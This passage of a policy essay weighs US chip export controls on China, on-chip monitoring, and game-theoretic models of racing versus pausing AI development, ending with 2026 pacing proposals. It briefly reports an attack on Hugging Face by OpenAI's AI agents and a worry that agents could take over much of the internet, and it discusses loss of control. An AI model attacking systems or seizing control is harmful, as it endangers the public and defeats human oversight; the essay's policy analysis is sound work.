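The government has been more cautious about restricting Chinese models. As of October, it had neither banned them nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines bans on government purchases, barriers to distillation and support for American competitors. On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

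Marginal risk gives some support to the exemption for American open models. As long as they trail both the closed models and the best Chinese open ones, publishing another adds little to what attackers can already download. But the exemption depends on how a company releases a model, not on the capabilities that could make it dangerous. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, exempt models might face review later if their abilities advance sharply. Review of an open model has to come before publication to be of much use, whereas a company can still restrict access to a closed model after a late review. The government could ask developers to submit any open model for review before publication if it outperforms the best weights already available, which would limit review to the few releases that add the most to what attackers can download.

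## Do chip export controls slow a rival or strengthen it?

Chip controls immediately limit a rival's computing power, but they also give it a reason to make its own chips and to do more with the ones it has. The controls limit the rival less as it finds replacements. Its own production starts small because a chip industry takes years to build. That production could eventually give the rival more computing power than it would have bought abroad, and foreign governments couldn't cut off the supply.

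Chip export controls can help the country that imposes them at first but hurt it after a few years. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rival replaces foreign chips before advanced AI becomes important.

### Three years or ten

Suppose a rival that can buy foreign chips would have 50% of the leader's computing power throughout the next decade. Export controls immediately cut that to 10%, but the rival's own chip industry then adds 8 percentage points a year.

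| Years after the controls begin | Rival's computing power without controls (leader = 100) | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 18 |
| 3 | 50 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 90 |

If advanced AI arrives after three years, the controls have helped the leader, because the rival has 34 instead of 50. If it arrives after ten, they have hurt, because the rival has 90. The turning point comes after

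initial shortfall / points regained per year = 40 / 8 = 5 years.

People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about the policy if they expect advanced AI at different times. Suppose it will arrive in either year three or year ten, and the value of the controls is proportional to the gap between the two columns. That value is then 16 if AI arrives early and −40 if it arrives late, so the controls break even when the probability of early arrival is 40 / (16 + 40), or about 0.71. Someone who gives early arrival an 80% chance should favour the controls, and someone who gives it 60% should oppose them.

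The speed of substitution matters too. If the rival regains fewer than 4 points a year, the controls still help after ten years. If it regains more than about 13 points a year, they already hurt after three years. The arrival date of advanced AI determines whether the controls help or hurt only if the speed is between those two rates.

In 2025, the US government proposed a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the analyst Timothy B. Lee thought the rules made sense if transformative AI was three to five years away. Over a longer period, he warned, countries facing burdensome licences would turn to Chinese suppliers as Chinese chips improved.

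### How the rules changed

In 2019 the first Trump administration cut off Huawei, China's leading telecoms equipment maker, from American technology, including chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips and the parts used to build those machines.

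Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and earned $12–15 billion from it in China in 2024. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licences. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making them.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. A rule in January 2026 made licences possible. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

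The government tightened the rules again in November 2026, when it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to supply these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The rule also formally repealed most of the worldwide licensing system that Lee had criticised and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

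### How many H200s did China buy?

By mid-May 2026 the US government had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had bought any. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". In August China let in some deliveries under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer could have up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

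Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The sales were about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, they would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

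That is far fewer than opponents of the sales had feared. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until at least 2028 or 2029.

### Why Beijing held back

Brookings gives four reasons why the Chinese government discouraged the purchases:

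- It puts building its own chip industry ahead of having the best AI models today.
- The H20 reversals taught it that Washington could withdraw any chip that Chinese companies came to depend on.
- Chinese developers can partly work around the shortage by designing models for domestic chips.
- It cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the most capable model.

McGuire thought instead that Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20s earlier to bargain for better chips. If so, it should have bought H200s eagerly once they were on offer. But it waited about eight months and then let in a limited number, which fits the Brookings account better.

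The episode also tested a proposal from people who worry about substitution. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* advised letting American companies sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken its incentive to develop its own. The H200 was such a chip, and offering it did not weaken that incentive. But the offer came after three years of controls and two reversals over the H20, so its failure doesn't show that steady sales from 2022 onwards would have failed.

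Imposing the controls and keeping them are therefore different decisions, and one could help even if the other harms. If the 2022 controls pushed China into a domestic chip programme that it will now continue whatever Washington does, imposing them may have been a mistake. But lifting them now would give up the remaining limits on China's access to chips without ending that programme. And while Beijing limits its own companies' purchases, lifting the ban on a particular chip may make little difference either way.

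Controls on chipmaking machines are a separate case because Chinese factories still buy many foreign machines. CSIS reports that many American toolmakers' sales to China have kept growing, though Chinese chipmakers' efforts to replace American equipment have slowed that growth.

### How good are Chinese chips, and how many are there?

The main evidence that denial is working is the quality and number of Chinese chips. In late 2025, according to McGuire, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Under the chipmakers' published plans, the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's plans showed its 2026 chips as less powerful than the Ascend 910C, which it already sold.

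McGuire attributes this to the controls on chipmaking machines. They have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from making chips in volume with any process more advanced than "7-nanometre", which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

McGuire also estimated each company's total computing power by multiplying the number of chips it was expected to produce by the computing power of each chip. In the middle scenario, Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026 and produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. That figure falls to 1% in 2027. In a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei, with two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the figure still falls from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

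Some figures for 2026 are now available to compare with these forecasts. The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). At that pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million for the full year, close to McGuire's middle scenario. The four other Chinese suppliers IDC named together shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's, including them would raise the Chinese total to about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

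American officials have underestimated Chinese supply before. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but according to IDC, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months alone. Part of the difference may be chips that Chinese factories did not make. McGuire reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million of the silicon dies inside Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, so shipments may overstate how far Chinese manufacturing has come.

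Other evidence that denial works is weaker. CSIS notes that China's output of all kinds of chips fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the controls began only in October, so they cannot explain much of the fall over the whole year.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the best Western chips were about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only about three times as powerful by the time it compared Nvidia's B200 with the Ascend 910C. This gap is smaller than McGuire's, and it began to narrow before the 2022 controls. If McGuire's forecast is right, the gap has since begun to widen.

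### Who supplies China's market?

People who think the controls have backfired point instead to China's AI chip market. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of that market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). According to IDC, its share had fallen to 34% by the first half of 2026, while Huawei had 28% and the other four Chinese companies had 19% between them, for a combined Chinese share of 47%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) puts the Chinese share slightly higher, at over half.

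A chipmaker's market share can grow without any increase in computing power. Nvidia shipped 44% fewer chips than in the first half of 2025, a drop of roughly 530,000, while Huawei's shipments rose by at most about 270,000. Huawei's share would have grown even if it had made no more chips, because Nvidia was selling fewer. Market share here also counts every chip equally, regardless of how powerful it is.

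IDC did not specify which chips made up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they included banned Blackwell models, as the Chinese news site ifeng pointed out in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few can have been H200s, since Kessler reported minimal exports in July. If many were Blackwells, the controls are being evaded on a large scale. Brookings wrote in June that American companies had no share of the Chinese market, which is hard to reconcile with shipments of 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months.

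The growth of Chinese toolmakers is better evidence of substitution, because more advanced chips will depend on their equipment. According to CSIS, they had 10–15% of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, though much of this equipment probably makes older types of chip. Chinese scientists have also reportedly built a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and the Chinese one reportedly used parts from older ASML models.

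### Why are Chinese models only months behind?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States has ten times China's computing power for AI, but that its models are only about eight months ahead. McGuire reports that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in computing power would put the United States about nineteen months ahead, so something other than computing power is keeping China closer.

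Export controls could strengthen China by pushing its companies to develop better methods. DeepSeek's low-cost models of January 2025 almost matched the best American ones, and the company's newer V4 is designed to run on Huawei's chips. People who argue that the controls lead China to replace American chips with its own see these models as innovation driven by that pressure. But American developers can copy methods that Chinese companies publish, so more efficient training doesn't only help China.

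Chinese developers may also be learning from American models through distillation, or training on American chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported, without describing the evidence, that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. If this is right, the small lag shows that the controls had gaps, but it is weak evidence about whether Chinese chips can replace American ones. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

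### What would China have done without controls?

We can't observe what China would have done without export controls. The timeline example assumed that it would have kept buying foreign chips and never improved its position, but its government wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. In 2014 and 2015 it began an effort to meet 70% of domestic chip demand by the end of 2025. That effort has since received an estimated $150 billion of public money.

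Suppose the rival in the example would have gained 4 points a year from its own industry even without controls. It would then have 62 points after three years and 90 after ten without controls, compared with 34 and 90 with them. The controls would now help until year ten, instead of hurting from year five, even though the rival's path under controls is the same. The result depends on how much faster the controls make the rival build its own industry, which a chart of Chinese chip production cannot show.

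CSIS argues that the controls made a large difference. China met only about 30% of its domestic chip demand by 2025, and its chip buyers had long preferred better foreign products despite decades of official pressure. The controls gave those buyers their own reason to switch to domestic suppliers, because they might lose access to foreign chips at any time. The timing of the toolmakers' growth fits this explanation.

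Other evidence suggests that much of the switch would have happened anyway. According to CSIS, the switch is most visible in older, simpler chips, which the controls on AI chips do not cover. Companies may be guarding against future controls, but government orders and better domestic products would have the same result. Brookings describes how China kept Visa and MasterCard out of its domestic payments market from the early 2000s while its own network, UnionPay, improved. MasterCard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024. Brookings uses this example to explain why Beijing turned down the H200, but it also shows China replacing an American service that nobody had threatened to withdraw.

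### Which observations would help?

Several developments over the next two years should show whether Chinese companies can do without American chips.

| What to watch | If denial is stronger | If substitution is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of Chinese models once companies lose rented chips | It grows during 2027 | It barely changes |
| Huawei's Ascend 960, planned for late 2027 as its first chip to outperform the H200 | Late or scarce | On time and in large numbers |
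| Chips more advanced than 7-nanometre | Small batches, made with imported machines | Mass production with Chinese machines |
| China's total computing power compared with America's | Keeps falling behind | Starts to catch up |

The first is the most useful because the November rule is close to an experiment. If rented American chips have been helping Chinese models keep up, the lag should grow when companies lose access to them. Better methods or continued smuggling could still hide the effect, so analysts would need to know where companies trained their models as well as how good the models are.

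None of these would show whether the controls caused the substitution. To test that, researchers could compare products covered by the controls with similar products that are not, and see where Chinese suppliers gained faster after 2022. They could also compare Huawei, which lost access to American technology in 2019, with Chinese companies that kept it for three more years. Both comparisons would be better evidence than another figure for Nvidia's market share, but they would be imperfect, because Huawei was already unusually capable and companies can prepare for controls they do not yet face.

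### Leverage or obstacle?

People who want the same outcome and expect advanced AI equally soon can still disagree about chip controls. Suppose Ana and Ben both think advanced AI is a few years away and want the United States and China to agree on a pause. Both put the chance of an agreement without controls at 20%. Ana thinks controls would raise it to 30%, because China would make concessions to have them lifted. Ben thinks controls would lower it to 10%, because China would see a proposed pause as another attempt to keep it behind.

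If an agreement is worth 100, the controls are worth +10 on Ana's view and −10 on Ben's. Suppose both think slowing China is worth another 4 by itself, because it leaves more time to negotiate. The totals are then +14 and −6. Someone unsure who is right should support the controls if Ana's view is more than 30% likely to be right.

Export controls give the United States leverage in a negotiation only if China wants what is being withheld and believes that an agreement would deliver it. The H200 episode suggests that China does not want that particular chip enough, and the H20 reversals give it reason to doubt a promise of access, because Washington banned a product that it had previously allowed. Leverage also shrinks as Chinese suppliers improve, so Ana should want to use it soon. Her case is stronger for chipmaking machines, which Chinese companies still want.

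Recent diplomacy offers some evidence for both Ben's view and Ana's. Chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in May 2026, according to the US trade representative, so neither government was then treating them as its main bargaining issue. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that in November Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Ben can say that controls endanger the relationship any agreement would need. Ana can answer that Beijing would not react so strongly to something it did not care about.

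The United States might satisfy both by stating in advance which controls it would lift in return for a verifiable pause. Ana would have a concrete offer to bargain with, and China would have less reason to believe that the controls would stay whatever it did. But lifting them would give China more computing power for any later race, so the United States would need to be confident that it could detect cheating.

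### Monitoring built into chips

Hardware or software built into AI chips could report where a chip is or how its owner is using it. Location reports would expose smuggling, and under one US Senate proposal, the Commerce Department would be asked to track AI chips for that purpose. Usage reports could show whether a data centre was training a model above an agreed limit, with less need for on-site inspectors.

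The same technology could entrench whoever controls it. A government that could see how foreign companies used their chips would learn a great deal about its competitors, and one that could also switch the chips off would have power over them. The system could make an agreement possible if both countries shared control and could check it for tampering. But if only the United States had control, it could use a system introduced for safety to protect its lead, even after the original danger had passed.

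Two supporters of a verified pause might therefore disagree about whether the United States should start monitoring alone. One might expect other countries to join once the technology was shown to work, while the other might expect monitoring to drive them away from American chips. China's earlier warnings about the security of the H20 suggest that this risk is serious. Chinese suppliers also made at least 47% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and monitors in American chips would miss these. If controls or fear of monitoring increased that share, an agreement would depend even more on Chinese companies building compatible monitors into their own chips.

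## Is it safer to race or to hold back?

Even a perfectly monitored pause is worth having only if holding back is safer than racing. That depends mainly on four questions:

- How much does speed raise the risk of losing control of AI?
- How much does the winner gain, and for how long?
- Would rivals slow down too?
- Would developers spend the extra time making AI safer?

Two governments could agree on the first two and both race anyway, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

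### Knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

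A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, if they don't care who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
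| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know even its own capability has to choose one safety level for every situation. If skill is likely to decide the race, cutting corners is rarely worth the danger. But a team that knows it is weak can see that cutting corners is its best chance of winning. And if two teams know they are almost level, each has a reason to take slightly fewer precautions than the other. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

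A single decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help, but in a race, rivals also learn it and react. The pattern in the table has exceptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, if they know nothing.

This result applies to information about how strong each team is, when all the teams choose once and at the same time. It doesn't show whether a team should be able to see that a rival has kept a promise to slow down.

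### When racing stops being the best reply

In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses instead of racing makes its work as safe as possible. It can still win, just more slowly. The model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
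- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unpredictable the race is. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed helps.

If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A pausing state that wins faces no such risk.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races alone has an 82% chance. If the rival pauses, then

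value of pausing = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

value of racing = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

If its rival pauses, a state should also pause when C is above about 1.6, the point at which racing and pausing are equally good. If its rival races, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 8.9, so above that level a state should pause whatever its rival does.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Rival pauses: pause / race | Rival races: pause / race | Best choice |
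|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 | Race |
| 4 | 0.50 / 0.20 | −0.31 / −0.18 | Copy the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 | Pause |

When C is 1, both states race and get 0.28 each, though they would get 0.50 each if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is 4, the world is called Trust. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable there, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. When C is 10, the world is called Safe Harmony, and racing is a mistake whatever the rival does.

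The fourth world, Subversion, can arise only if the states are unequal. Suppose one is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard does best to pause only if C is above about 3.6.

The thresholds also depend on the prize and on how much racing helps. For evenly matched rivals, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the upper threshold from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 2.2.

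Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government puts C nearer to 1 or to 10.

### Is 15% the right figure?

The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers about how likely advanced AI is to turn out very badly. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But these estimates cover the total risk from AI, and the choice between racing and pausing depends on how much of that risk racing adds.

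Suppose racing carries a 15% risk but pausing still carries 10%, because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe even with more time. The two thresholds then rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6 and 29. A state that puts C at 4 should now race even if its rival pauses.

The 15% also determines how much faster a racing state goes in the model, so changing it changes both the danger and the reward of racing. The table separates these two effects for level rivals. In each pair, the first number is the cost above which a state should pause if its rival does, and the second is the cost above which it should pause whatever its rival does.

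| Risk if a racing state wins | Speed gain rises with risk (the paper's model) | Speed gain stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the paper's model, a more dangerous race makes pausing alone harder to justify, because the rival that keeps racing also gets faster. If the speed gain from racing is fixed, more danger makes pausing easier to justify in every case. To inform this choice, forecasters should therefore estimate separately how much risk racing adds and how much time it saves.

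Nobody has measured either. Amodei bases his concern partly on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. He worries that similar but more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That is a reason to think the risk is rising, but it doesn't show how much a slower pace would reduce that risk.

### Can rivals see each other slow down?

In the models so far, each side chooses once. Real developers can respond to each other over time, which makes cooperation easier if they can see what the others are doing.

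*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms over time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing (staying within the threshold) are both stable. When it is high, pacing is stable but endless racing is not. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by staying within the threshold.

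The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so they could race even when the risk is far too large for everyone else. That is an argument for regulation even if firms understand the danger perfectly.

Firms often use new models internally before releasing them. If rivals can't see this work, a firm can promise to pace but secretly race, building a lasting lead before anyone finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, firms will therefore keep pacing only if secret racing would be discovered quickly. In one of the paper's examples, which assumes a constant risk, making that risk 50% higher means that discovery can take about seven times as long before pacing breaks down. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

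The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing AI but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop after a limited time. If that news travels slowly enough, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster eventually becomes certain.

They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, both firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, either an immediate stop or an endless race is stable. With a lot of trust, an endless race between two sensible firms becomes very unlikely. Faster detection doesn't always help. With moderate trust, it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Detection has to become even faster before stopping is stable again.

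These results are compatible with the earlier result about harmful information. A team can start cutting corners when it learns that a rival is nearly level, but knowing that the rival has stopped can make it safe for the team to stop too. An inspection system could try to report whether companies keep to agreed limits without revealing exactly how advanced their models are, though this would be difficult when the limits depend on a model's abilities.

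The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh differ on what a pause achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger, because only further development is risky. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI models that are already beyond the safety threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up. If they are far beyond it, catching up takes so long that both firms prefer to keep racing. On that view, if rivals take too long to agree on a pause, they may no longer want one.

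### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online to play in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

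The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. Depending on the group, the chance of this was up to 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who had played Unsafe in every round. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

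The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The pattern was different among players who had just played Unsafe. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. And a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a real loss of control would hurt both.

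The copying fits the models in which each side's best choice is to do what the other does. If it carries over to companies and governments, a visible decision to slow down or speed up might spread.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing assume that someone could build AGI soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

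Two further arguments strengthen this case. Slowing down AI could also slow down safety research, because researchers may need more advanced models both to study and to help them work out how to make advanced AI safe. And if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, even a small lead could quickly become decisive.

The case for racing is strongest when the rival is certain to race and is also more reckless. Suppose we change only one number in the model by Roussel and colleagues, raising the risk of catastrophe if the rival wins from 15% to 30%. If a competitor level with the rival also races, the overall risk is 22.5%, the average of 15% and 30%. If it pauses, the rival wins 82% of the time and the overall risk is 24.5%. Racing is then both safer and more likely to win, however bad losing control would be.

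Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. They think that situation is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race, and one that holds back can use diplomacy, sanctions or threats to discourage its rival from racing.

Their illustrative payoffs show how much depends on this reply. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing is better when the rival races and equally good when it holds back. But if racing would make the rival certain to race, then racing is worth 1, and holding back is worth more as long as it reduces the rival's chance of racing to below two-thirds. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but people who disagree about racing could usefully argue about how likely the rival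 is to race if the other side holds back.

They also doubt that a small lead would let anyone dominate the world, because a rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the data centres or catch up soon afterwards. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But test scores don't measure military power, and past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI begins to improve itself.

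Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models can help safety research. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests that find a dangerous model are also of little use if its developer can't risk stopping. And some dangers need political solutions that faster AI development doesn't produce, such as an agreement that would keep the side losing the race from starting a war.

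A state that is ahead can hold back more safely than one that is level with its rival, so the United States could use some of its estimated eight-month lead to work on safety without being overtaken.

### Does a pause store up a jump?

Some people object that pausing AI development would only make later progress more sudden. If a government bans larger training runs, factories can still make chips and researchers can still find better methods. When the ban ends, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once.

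Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run would quadruple every year without a pause. If a three-year pause begins but the supply of chips keeps growing at the same rate, a developer can go straight to a run 64 times as large when the pause ends. The resulting model arrives about when it would have anyway, but nobody has had a chance to study the models in between.

The jump is smaller if the pause discourages investment in chips. If available computing power only doubles each year, the first run after the three-year pause is 8 times as large as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that size after 18 months. The pause therefore delays runs of that size by 18 months, but it still causes a jump.

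Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on what researchers could learn from existing models in three years. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which makes extra time more valuable now.

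Governments could also reduce the jump by limiting how much larger each new training run may be once a pause ends, or by slowing development steadily instead of stopping it. The jump after a short wait would be small. If training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the rate that McGuire reported, a 90-day wait allows the next run to be only about 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

None of the formal models above can test this objection. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart, and firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have a maximum speed that a pause doesn't raise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closest to addressing it when they discuss countries that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They expect chips and methods to keep improving during such a standoff, until developers could advance AI without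 huge data centres. A long pause would therefore become harder to enforce as well as riskier to end.

### What the 2026 proposals assume

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. That position makes sense if winning brings a large and lasting advantage and slowing down would not persuade China to do the same.

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", assumes that rivals could slow down together if they had the tools, and it calls for an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these tools as a way to slow down if that becomes necessary, so someone who thinks racing is currently right could sign the letter. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

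The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be needed but that no single company could risk going first. According to Fudenberg and Koh, both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. If they meant it, their companies are closer to the Trust world, where each side would stop if the other did, than to one where each would race regardless.

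Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government support, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors may be illegal.

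In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 suggests how much longer a company thinks it can wait if its competitors must wait too.

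The proposal assumes that a few months between models is enough to make them noticeably safer, and that China won't overtake the United States in the meantime. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, three waits would use up an eight-month lead. The real delay should be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But a shorter delay also provides less extra time for safety research.

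Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, the use of rules meant to restrain an industry to benefit the companies already in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a limit on everyone's speed could help it stay ahead.

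Karpf thinks an unregulated race for market share and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he questions whether the industry should be trusted to police itself. Someone could therefore accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still want people outside the industry to write the rules.

Anthropic's interest doesn't show that its proposal would do harm, since a rule can help both the leading company and the public. The proposal would be harmful if it kept smaller competitors out while the leaders raced on, because the most dangerous models would then arrive just as soon, and fewer companies could challenge their developers. A waiting period for only the most capable models would mainly restrict the leaders, including Anthropic, while expensive audits for every developer would burden small companies more. Critics and supporters could settle part of their dispute by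 checking which companies a draft law would slow down, and by how much.

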